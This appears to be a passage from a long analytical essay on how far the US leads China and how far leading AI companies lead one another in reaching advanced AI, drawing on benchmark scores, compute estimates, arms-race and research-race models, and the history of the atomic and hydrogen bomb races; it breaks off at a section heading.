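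The race looks closest when the gap is given as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the performance gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). It had fallen to about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily. Stanford University's annual AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). That was a month before Bloomberg's 9%, so the two percentages can't measure the same thing. Bloomberg's series is good evidence that China was catching up, but neither group's figures can be converted into months.

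Experts also disagree about the size of the lead. In October, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, estimated that America was about six months ahead, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, agreed that America was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that the gap was two to three months. Each man's background gives him some reason to see the gap as he does. Sullivan, for example, credited the lead largely to America's access to advanced chips, and he was in office when Washington began restricting China's supply.

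The October scores fit Sullivan's estimate better than Zhang's. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on Epoch's index without taking first place. K3's score of 158 was therefore at least eight points below the top, or about seven months at the usual pace, though a newer Chinese model may have narrowed the gap. Mantell and Stewart also found that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

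More recent news points to a longer lead. Z.ai has missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. However, Chinese companies have beaten such forecasts of delay before.

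All these figures describe a race in which American companies are moving quickly. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States, for example by training on the outputs of American models. If much of China's progress depends on the United States, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the lead would shrink by less than the time America lost.

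### Each side's share of compute

The available figures on chips are rough, even though chips should be easier to count than capabilities. Sullivan said that China produces only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, the dominant American chip company, but that smuggling and remote access to chips in other countries bring China's effective share closer to 40%.

The 40% figure could mean two things. If China has 40% of the two countries' combined compute, the United States has 60%, or one and a half times as much. If China has 40% as much compute as the United States, the split is about 71% to 29%, and the United States has two and a half times as much. Both ratios are far below the tenfold advantage that Astral Codex Ten equated with a lead of one to two years in 2025.

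If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a 1.5-fold advantage would be worth two to four months and a 2.5-fold advantage five to ten months. These estimates are close to the range from test scores, but they rest on Alexander's rough conversion and a remark Sullivan made at a public forum. Smuggling is also hard to measure. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia alone.

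Compute also doesn't reliably predict how good a model will be. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released less than six months later. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and K2.5 scores 148.2. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took nearly 90 times as much computation as K2.5 and scores 147.4. Epoch labels its compute figures for the two American models speculative, but even large errors would leave a wide difference in efficiency. The difference arises partly because developers of later models can use what the field learned from earlier ones.

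### The lead among companies

The leading American companies are so close that the order changes every few weeks. On Epoch's index, Google took first place from OpenAI in November 2025, OpenAI took it back in December, Google regained it in February 2026, and OpenAI retook it in March. The differences were often smaller than the error in the scores, so some of these changes may not have been real.

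A company can also recover from a clear deficit. In late November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, about the same as GPT-5 had scored three and a half months earlier. Ten weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3, higher than any model released before that day. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day, and it scored 155.9.

In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, according to Mantell and Stewart. Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and brought Google closer to first place than at any time since February.

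### Models that nobody outside has tested

All the scores so far are for models that outsiders could test, but companies use their models before they release them. If the race is to build AI that can do AI research, the internal models are the relevant ones to compare.

The true lead is the public lead plus the difference in how long the two sides hold their models back. If American companies waited three months before releasing a model and Chinese companies waited one, an American public lead of six months would be a true lead of eight. If both waited three months, the public lead would equal the true lead, even though both sides' best models were unreleased.

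The time companies take to release a model varies. According to Epoch's records, OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and on April 16, 2025, nearly four months later, released the version that Epoch tested. OpenAI must have had a working version before the announcement. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a comparison of generally available models would have left it out. These cases suggest that American companies hold models back longer than Chinese ones, but they are too few to give a reliable average, and a Chinese company could have a stronger model that it hasn't announced.

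In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite the evaluator METR on the gap between the models that companies deploy and the ones they use internally, and analyze how that gap affects a race. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and each sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. With a six-month delay, a firm that went at full speed while its rival paused would be six months ahead before the rival noticed.

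A hidden lead of a few months would be larger than any recent public lead among the top American companies. Between countries, a few hidden months would change the size of the lead but probably not which country holds it.

### A range for the lead and the spread

A lead of three to nine months for the United States over China fits most of this evidence, with six as a reasonable middle value. The bottom of the range matches Kimi K3's delay on general tests in July and the upper end of Zhang's estimate. The top allows for CAISI's figure of eight months, for unreleased American models and for the delays now expected in China. The lead would be a few weeks only if the hacking tests were irrelevant and American companies had no better unreleased models.

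The spread, σ, has to cover uncertainty about the present lead as well as future changes in it. Uncertainty about public models and uncertainty about hidden ones might each have a standard deviation of two months. The lead also changes over time. In SCSP's reading of Epoch's index, the American lead grew from about three points in January 2025 to about nine that November. It was back to five when K3 appeared. At 14 index points a year, that is a gain of five months and then a loss of more than three.

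Suppose that the lead typically moves by four months in a year and that these movements accumulate at random. Adding the uncertainty about the present lead gives the final lead a standard deviation of about five months if advanced AI is one year away (σ = 2.7 months) and eight and a half months if it is four years away (σ = 4.7 months). Rare events, such as a major theft or the sudden loss of a chip supply, justify a somewhat higher upper limit, so a fair range for σ is three to six months.

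The leading company is usually no more than two months ahead of its nearest rival. Anthropic gained more than three months on the frontier in ten weeks, so a σ below two months would be hard to defend. A σ far above four months would imply that companies often fall a year behind one another, which the leading three haven't done recently. Gan's much larger σ, about 13 months, is an assumption of his model.

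| | United States over China | Leading company over its nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Lead (months) | 3 to 9 | 0 to 2 |
| σ (months) | 3 to 6 | 2 to 4 |
| Leader's chance of arriving first | 62% to 95% | 50% to 73% |
| Gain from one more month of lead (points) | 1 to 6 | 6 to 12 |

The column for companies includes only one rival, and each further competitor lowers the leader's chance. If one of three tied companies gains a month on both others, its chance of reaching advanced AI first rises from 33% to between 39% and 45%. That increase is larger than the United States would get from an extra month over China in almost any of these cases.

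## How much rivals speed up in reply

All those gains depend on the assumption that the rival carries on as before. It may instead speed up, become discouraged or attack the leader's project. Or it may change nothing, because it is already going as fast as it can.

As before, side A would reach advanced AI in month 36 and side B in month 42, with a spread of six months. A then finds a way to save six months. The sizes of B's replies in this table are invented.

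| B's reply | A arrives (month) | B arrives (month) | A's lead (months) | A's chance of arriving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has not yet sped up | 36 | 42 | 6 | 73% |
| None, because B is already at its limit | 30 | 42 | 12 | 88% |
| B matches A and saves six months too | 30 | 36 | 6 | 73% |
| B loses heart and takes three months longer | 30 | 45 | 15 | 92% |
| B sabotages A, which costs A four months | 34 | 42 | 8 | 79% |

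If B matches A's speedup, A's whole gain in the odds is cancelled. If B is discouraged instead, A gains more. If B sabotages A, that cancels part of A's gain and makes advanced AI arrive later than if B had left A alone.

A rival can also respond by competing in a different field. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) gives the example of castle designers competing with makers of siege equipment. A country that is behind on frontier models might concentrate on spreading AI through its economy. That could make reaching advanced AI first less valuable, though it wouldn't change who gets there first.

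### When a spiral settles and when it runs away

The usual model of an action-reaction spiral, in which each side's increase in effort causes the other to increase its own, comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x and y are the two sides' levels of effort, then

rate of change of x = m·y − a·x + g

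rate of change of y = n·x − b·y + h

The numbers m and n measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's effort. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", meaning that the more a side already spends, the harder it is to spend more. The constants g and h, which he called "grievance", are what each side would add regardless of what the other did.

Suppose two countries, A and B, spend money on AI. Each year, each country raises its spending by a quarter of what its rival spends plus a fixed $10 billion, and cuts it by half of what it spends itself. Both settle at $40 billion a year. If A then raises its fixed addition to $20 billion, A settles at about $67 billion and B at about $53 billion, so B spends 50 cents more for every extra dollar from A. This reply ratio is n/b, where n is B's reaction to A's spending (a quarter) and b is B's fatigue, the rate at which it cuts its own spending (half).

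If each side's success rate is proportional to its spending, A's chance of arriving first rises from 50% to 56%. It would have risen to 60% if B had stayed at $40 billion, so B's reply cancels nearly half of A's gain. The reply also brings the discovery closer, because the two countries together now spend $120 billion instead of $100 billion.

Spending levels off if the amounts each side adds per extra dollar from its rival multiply to less than one. Here they multiply to a quarter. If each side instead added two dollars for every extra dollar from its rival, the product would be four, and spending would keep growing until something outside the equations, such as a budget crisis or a war, stopped it.

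However, if the two sides have the same reaction and the same fatigue, the gap between their spending levels off even while both totals keep growing. It settles at (g − h)/(m + a), the difference between their fixed additions divided by the sum of reaction and fatigue. With a reaction of a half, a fatigue of a quarter, and a fixed addition $10 billion larger for A than for B, A eventually spends about $13 billion a year more than B. That gives A a 57% chance of arriving first when B spends $40 billion, but only a 51% chance when B spends $400 billion.

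Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". According to Smith, most surveys find only limited evidence in military spending data that governments follow stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted the equations better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

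Even when both sides spend more, they may not be reacting to each other. Richardson counted the growth in the European alliances' military budgets between 1908 and 1914 as support for his model. Smith points out that budgets would grow in the same way if each country's own arms industry were driving them, or if both countries were reacting to a third. The same problem applies to AI spending. American and Chinese companies would both have spent more after 2022 even if they had learned from ChatGPT only that people wanted chatbots.

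### When a lead discourages the follower

Economists who study research races have found conditions in which the follower gives up instead of speeding up. The firms in their models respond to whether they can still win, while the countries in Richardson's model respond to how many arms their rival has.

In one example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm needs a fixed number of steps to make a discovery. In each period it can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one, and it learns what its rival did only when the period ends. Firms that are tied near the finish both take two steps per period. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then slows to one step per period because it no longer has a rival.

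A firm exactly one step behind might quit or sprint, and the leader can't tell which. The leader sprints more often when the prize is larger. If a two-step sprint costs 1 and the leader has three steps left, the leader sprints 71% of the time for a prize worth 9 and 88% of the time for a prize worth 19. A follower two steps behind stays out of the race even when the prize is larger, because it still can't expect to catch up.

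Harris and Vickers found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and that when competition does affect the winner, it does so only in the first stage. In the main model of their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where progress depends partly on luck, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows.

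In these models, a rival's reply depends on who speeds up. The race slows when the leader pulls further ahead and intensifies when the follower closes the gap. In Richardson's arms-race model, by contrast, either move would provoke the other side. So if AI developers behave like the firms in Harris and Vickers, an American acceleration should discourage China, and a Chinese one should push the United States to speed up.

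The discouraging effect is probably weak in AI now. A firm in these models quits because it can't expect to take the lead and second place pays nothing. Among American companies, the lead changes every few months, so a company slightly behind has good reason to continue. China has trailed for years without giving up. Its companies can earn money from the second-best model, and its government wants AI for its own purposes whether or not America has it first. Being six months behind evidently hasn't discouraged Chinese developers, though being several years behind might.

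### Treating the rival as standing still

The easiest mistake is to calculate what a speed-up would gain if the rival kept its current pace, then repeat the calculation after the rival has caught up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how far competition can push a dangerous technology by modeling a firm that always makes this mistake.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance at the same fixed speed until they decide to stop. The risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits rises as the more advanced firm goes further. A firm that always mistakenly believes its rival's technology will stay at its present level keeps expecting to take profits from the rival by going a little further, but the rival keeps up and those profits never arrive. It stops only when the gains it expects no longer outweigh the danger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that rational firms never go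 further than this mistaken firm would, provided that each sees at once when the other stops, though in some cases they go exactly as far.

In one example, two firms divide a prize according to the same logistic curve that turns a lead into a chance of winning. With the curve's sensitivity set to one, a firm that gets one unit ahead of a level rival raises its share from 50% to 73%. A firm that thinks its rival will stay put expects this 23-point gain each time it considers advancing one more unit. But both firms advance, so each still has half the prize.

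With the other settings that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their charts, the mistaken firm stops after about 3.5 units. It would stop after one unit if the firms always split the prize equally. Two rational firms can also go 3.5 units in equilibrium. Competition for a larger share makes them go 2.5 units further, but neither ends up with a larger share.

This result concerns how far firms go before stopping, so we can't use it to estimate how many months a rival saves by replying. It does show that rational people can run a race as far as people who ignore their rivals would. Each firm's decision may be sensible given what it expects the other to do, even though their efforts cancel out.

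### Advances the rival cannot see

A rival can't reply to an advance it doesn't know about. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. They show that the lead this delay gives a firm can remain even after its rival replies.

Suppose both firms are developing AI at half speed and one secretly switches to full speed. The other finds out after a delay of six months, by which time the first has done six months' worth of full-speed work and the second has done three. The second firm then switches to full speed too, but it can't go faster than the first, so the three-month gap remains. With a spread of six months, that gap raises the first firm's chance of arriving first from 50% to 62%.

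A follower that matches the leader's speed stops the lead from growing but doesn't remove it. To catch up, the follower has to go faster than the leader for a while, perhaps by copying what the leader has already worked out.

In this model, a secret sprint works only against a rival that was holding back, so if both firms are already at full speed, neither gains anything by hiding its work. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is moderate, firms can keep to a slower pace only if the delay before a rival notices a sprint is short enough. Otherwise each firm would do better by sprinting before the other could notice. If both expect this and race from the start, development speeds up and neither gains a lead.

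AI companies sometimes hold back finished models, so a rival that reacts only to public releases may start its response some months late. But it may hear about a model earlier from staff who change jobs, or it may assume that its competitors have better models than they have shown.

### Sabotage as a reply

A follower that can't catch up may try to stop the leader instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country would have very strong reasons to do this if it believed a rival was about to become powerful enough to dominate it. They expect it to consider covert sabotage and missile strikes, either of which they think could stop work at a particular data centre almost at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states adopt a policy of deterring one another from building superintelligence by standing ready to disable any project that tries.

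Sabotage differs from the other replies because a larger lead makes it more tempting. A rival that is two months behind can hope to win by working harder. For a rival that is two years behind and believes the leader is nearly finished, an attack may be the only way to avoid losing.

Sabotage is also hard to do well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to their intended targets, even in wars between countries that are good at them. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm built to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare and required detailed intelligence about its target. He was explaining why he doubted that America could halt China's AI programme by hacking it, but Chinese attackers would face similar obstacles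 in America. An attack on a data centre also leaves better chips and algorithms elsewhere untouched, so it is more likely to delay a country's progress than to end it.

The effect of sabotage on the odds depends on how likely an attack is and how long a delay it causes. Suppose racing gives a side a 12-month lead and an 88% chance of arriving first, but also creates a 10% chance of an attack that would erase that lead. The side's overall chance then falls to 84%. If the attack were certain, the side's chance would be 50%. So a small risk of sabotage removes only part of what a side gains by racing, although an attack might matter far more for other reasons, such as starting a war.

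### Whether racing makes the opponent race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, partly because it may persuade the opponent, wrongly, that the two sides could never have agreed to hold back.

Their scores for the four possible outcomes show how strong this effect has to be. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing scores higher whatever the opponent does. They lower the score for both sides racing from 2 to 1, because of the danger of catastrophe, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Holding back still scores 3 if the opponent also holds back and 0 if it races.

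If the opponent's choice is fixed, racing still never scores worse than restraint. Both score 3 when the opponent holds back, and racing scores 1 to restraint's 0 when the opponent races. Restraint can score higher only if it changes what the opponent does.

Suppose the opponent races with probability p if this side holds back and probability q if this side races. Holding back then scores 3 − 3p on average and racing scores 3 − 2q, so holding back is better if q is more than one and a half times p. If there is a 40% chance that China would race against an America that held back, American racing would have to raise that chance above 60% for holding back to be better. If the chance is already above two-thirds, racing scores better even if it makes China certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact scores, and different ones would move these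 thresholds. But showing that racing provokes an opponent a little isn't enough to show that holding back is better.

Gwern expects the provocation to come later. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he imagines the United States showing off its AGI, after which Xi Jinping declares a national emergency and China starts a crash programme to build its own within a year. Such a programme would start too late to change who reaches AGI first, and would only shorten the time for which the United States is the only country with it. If an earlier, less dramatic advance alarmed Beijing in the same way, the reaction would affect the odds.

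In his scenario, racing also adds little to a side's chance of reaching advanced AI first, because a side already on course to win by a year or two gains less than two percentage points from an extra month.

Advocates of speed usually answer that China will race whatever America does. Mateusz finds this claim more common than the argument that racing would be worth it even if it provoked China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

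If a rival is already going as fast as it can, it cannot speed up in reply, so America keeps every month it gains. That strengthens the case for speed. But believing that a rival is going as fast as it can may also help make it true. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops racing. If that suspicion is strong enough, two rational firms will both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.

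Another answer is that China wants to go faster but lacks the chips. Amodei's strategy, which Mateusz quotes, relies on cutting China off from them. Mateusz doubted that this would work for long and cited a forecast that China's computing capacity might match America's by late 2026. The forecast now looks wrong, given Sullivan's estimate that China's effective share is about 40%.

A shortage of chips limits how much a rival can speed up in reply, but does not prevent it from doing so. A laboratory can move chips from serving customers to research, which saves about 3.4 months in Gan's model. A government could also make companies pool their chips. Building more chip factories would help more but take years. So China's reply would probably be small if advanced AI is a year or two away, and could be much larger if it is five years away.

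### How AI companies have replied

Whether one developer's advance caused another to speed up depends on what the second developer would have done without it. It helps to check whether the second developer had already planned to speed up before the advance.

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best-known case of a rival speeding up. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April it announced that it was merging its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

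But Google had presented LaMDA, the language model behind the first version of Bard, in May 2021, so ChatGPT sped up the release of a chatbot Google was already building. The merger is better evidence that Google changed how it did research, though it is hard to say how many months that saved.

Google's spending responded more slowly. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported capital spending of $31.5 billion in 2022, $32.3 billion in 2023 and $52.5 billion in 2024. These totals include offices as well as data centres, so Google may have added more computing power in 2023 than they suggest. Still, the large rise came more than a year after ChatGPT's release, when customer demand gave Google a reason to build data centres even without a rival.

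The American reaction to DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released on 20 January 2025, looks even less like a speed-up. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to "pull up some releases", and on 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini. But when OpenAI announced o3-mini in December, it had said it planned to release the model around the end of January.

DeepSeek's R1 did not cause the spending announcements of January 2025 either. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, only a day after R1 came out, and on 3 January Microsoft had already announced its plan to spend $80 billion on data centres. R1 did strengthen calls in Congress for tighter chip controls. In April the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but this was meant to slow China down rather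 than speed up American development.

Anthropic and OpenAI released flagship models on the same day in February 2026. Both models must have been almost ready beforehand, because nobody can train one in a day. A quick reply like this changes which company leads the public rankings that week, but it is little evidence of which will reach advanced AI first.

The companies' leaders describe their own pace as partly a reply to their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined in, and that Amodei agreed but doubted anyone could enforce one. They also report that Amodei called in September for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. A chief executive risks little by saying this, because competitors are unlikely to test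 it. But if these leaders mean it, each company is going faster than it would if the others slowed down.

Even if companies would slow down when a rival did, they wouldn't necessarily speed up when a rival sped up. A company that already spends as much as its investors will allow can slow down but has little room to accelerate, so rivals may respond more to a slowdown than to a speed-up.

### Whether China is racing

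The most direct evidence on China's intentions is 2025 work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. He found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and concentration of resources supported the view that it was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many frontier models were open-weight. A country in an all-out race would be unlikely to release the weights of its best models.

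Mateusz reached a similar view in the same year. He thought AI was one of the Chinese Communist Party's major priorities but not clearly its top one, and that the party seemed more interested in particular uses of AI than in building a general intelligence. He also thought an American crash programme might prompt China to start its own.

Chinese policy has since become more ambitious, mostly in the same direction. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Those are targets for using AI, which a country could meet without having the best model. In October 2025 the party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other core technologies.

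China's push on chips is partly a response to the United States, but more to its export controls than to the speed of its AI development. China's main state fund for the chip industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first two rounds came before the broad US export controls of October 2022. The second round was already 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second, so the controls may explain part of the latest increase but clearly not all of it.

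Private spending rose too. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Its Chinese rival DeepSeek had released R1 a month earlier, and R1's success and the demand that followed are at least as likely to have caused the increase as anything the United States did. Alibaba's plan was also modest by American standards, since Alphabet said the same month that it planned to spend about $75 billion in 2025 alone.

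By 2026, Chinese models had come much closer to the American frontier. This is limited evidence of Beijing's intentions, because a country can catch up by copying, by using its chips more efficiently or by ordinary commercial effort. Moonshot still planned to publish Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, which would be odd for a country trying to get far ahead of everyone else but makes sense for a follower that wants customers. Z.ai's missed release and Moonshot's forecast of longer gaps between its models suggest that both companies want to go faster than their chips allow.

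This evidence is consistent with China trying hard to catch up and to stop depending on American chips. It doesn't show a national crash programme for AGI, although a secret one might leave few public signs. China could therefore increase its effort somewhat, mainly because its government could take chips from other uses and concentrate them on AGI, but it can't quickly obtain many more.

### How large the reply is likely to be

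These cases support a rough range for the pass-through from extra effort alone, excluding what rivals gain by copying or stealing. If the United States saved six months and alarm in Beijing led Chinese laboratories to shift some chips to research, they might save one or two months, a pass-through of up to about 0.3. It could be zero if the laboratories are already doing all they can. If the race lasted five years, new chip factories might raise the figure to 0.5 or more.

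With a lead of six months and a spread of four and a half months, the United States has about a 79% chance of arriving first. Saving six months would raise that to about 94% if China didn't speed up in reply, 91% if China saved 30% as much time, and 88% if it saved half as much.

For the leading American companies, a range of zero to 0.3 also seems fair. They already compete hard, and their fastest replies have mostly changed their models' release dates rather than how soon they can build them.

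## What happened in earlier technology races

Estimates of how rivals in AI will respond rest on a few years of evidence from an unfinished race. Several older technology races are over, and historians can now read some of both sides' records. For each, we can ask whether the rival was really racing, whether it sped up in response, whether it copied or stole technology, and whether extra speed changed who finished first or by how much.

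| Finish line | First to arrive | Second to arrive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 4 years 6 weeks |
| Hydrogen bomb, any design | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, two-stage design | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 3 years 3 weeks |
| Two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | United States, 21 May 1956 | 6 months |
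| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 20 February 1962 | 10 months |
| Person on the Moon | United States, 20 July 1969 | The Soviet Union never landed anyone | – |
| Draft of the human genome | Public project and Celera, 26 June 2000 | – | Tie |

### Germany and the first atomic bomb

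The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany, but Germany turned out not to be racing. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what a bomb would cost. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. About 1,000 people worked on the German project, and roughly 125,000 worked on the American one at its peak.

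According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get an atomic bomb, but they made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who didn't accept what they heard. Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before the first American test.

Extra speed therefore did not affect whether the United States or Germany arrived first. But nobody in Washington could have been sure of that in 1942, and it is fairer to judge the decision by what people knew then. If there seemed to be a one-in-three chance that Germany was making a serious attempt, hurrying was worth a third of what it would have been worth if the attempt had been certain.

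By late 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that there was no German bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, but hardly anyone else did. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* argues that the project's leaders should then have asked what they wanted the bomb for, since having it would immediately make other countries want one too.

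### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union sped up its work on an atomic bomb in response to American success. It had already started a small project during the war, but in May 1945 the project's leaders were asking for only about 400 more people. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme and told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, most of them mining uranium or building plants, Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

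In the special case where a rival starts in earnest only when the leader succeeds, the pass-through from the leader's speed-up to the rival's is close to one. If the United States had built the atomic bomb a year earlier, the Soviet crash programme would probably have started about a year earlier too, leaving much the same gap.

The Soviet Union also used stolen designs. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, in Scientific American, reports that the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory later acknowledged that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, estimates that Fuchs and another spy, Theodore Hall, saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The website is a weak source for such an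 important estimate, but the date of the next Soviet bomb is consistent with it. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb half as heavy and twice as powerful as the copy, which suggests that its designers could have built their first bomb without the stolen plans about two years later than they did.

On that estimate, the American lead would have been five to six years without espionage, so the spies shortened it by between a fifth and a third. They could not shorten it more, partly because a design is useless without material. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its uranium. Soviet scientists searching Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

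Stolen secrets also have to reach someone who is ready to use them. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a British report showing that an atomic bomb was feasible. The Soviets did not act on it for nearly a year, because the German army was approaching Moscow and their intelligence chief, Lavrenti Beria, suspected a trick.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms. Its designers can make it as powerful as they like by adding cheap fuel. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and others urged the United States to build a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer.

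On 30 October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The eight members present thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They thought it was not certain that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and argued that an American programme wouldn't deter a Soviet one. They also argued that if the Soviet Union used the weapon, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect from its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought it highly probable that existing instruments would detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

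The committee underestimated both countries. The United States tested a working design three years later and the Soviet Union six years later. The committee's members still wanted more fission bombs, and they supported work on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to make fission more efficient.

On 31 January 1950, President Truman overruled the advisers who opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, because he couldn't be sure that Stalin would hold back, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011). The chemist Harold Urey had argued bluntly for going ahead, saying that the United States should not "intentionally lose the armaments race".

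Soviet physicists began studying the hydrogen bomb after intelligence reports of American work on it, and by early 1949 Andrei Sakharov had invented a design called the Layer Cake. But Soviet leaders put off deciding to build a hydrogen bomb until Truman announced his decision to develop one, according to *The Race Accelerates* (1996), in which Goncharov, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, drew on the Soviet archives. They approved a programme 26 days after the announcement. The timing suggests that they were responding to Truman, but the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only six months earlier and might have moved on to the hydrogen bomb anyway.

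Espionage helped to start the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, but it also led part of the programme to pursue a design that didn't work. Fuchs had passed on an early American design in which an atomic bomb would ignite a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. American calculations showed in 1950 that it wouldn't work. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) report in *The H-Bomb* that Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952 that a Soviet programme based on this design must have failed in the same way. One Soviet team pursued it until the end of 1953.

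In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a two-stage design that worked. Radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel, which then ignites. The United States tested the design on 1 November 1952 in a shot called Mike, which had the force of ten million tons of TNT, but the device was too cumbersome to use as a weapon. A month later Beria ordered an all-out effort on the Layer Cake, which was due for testing in March 1953. The test took place that August, five months late, so the order doesn't seem to have saved much time.

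### How far ahead the United States was

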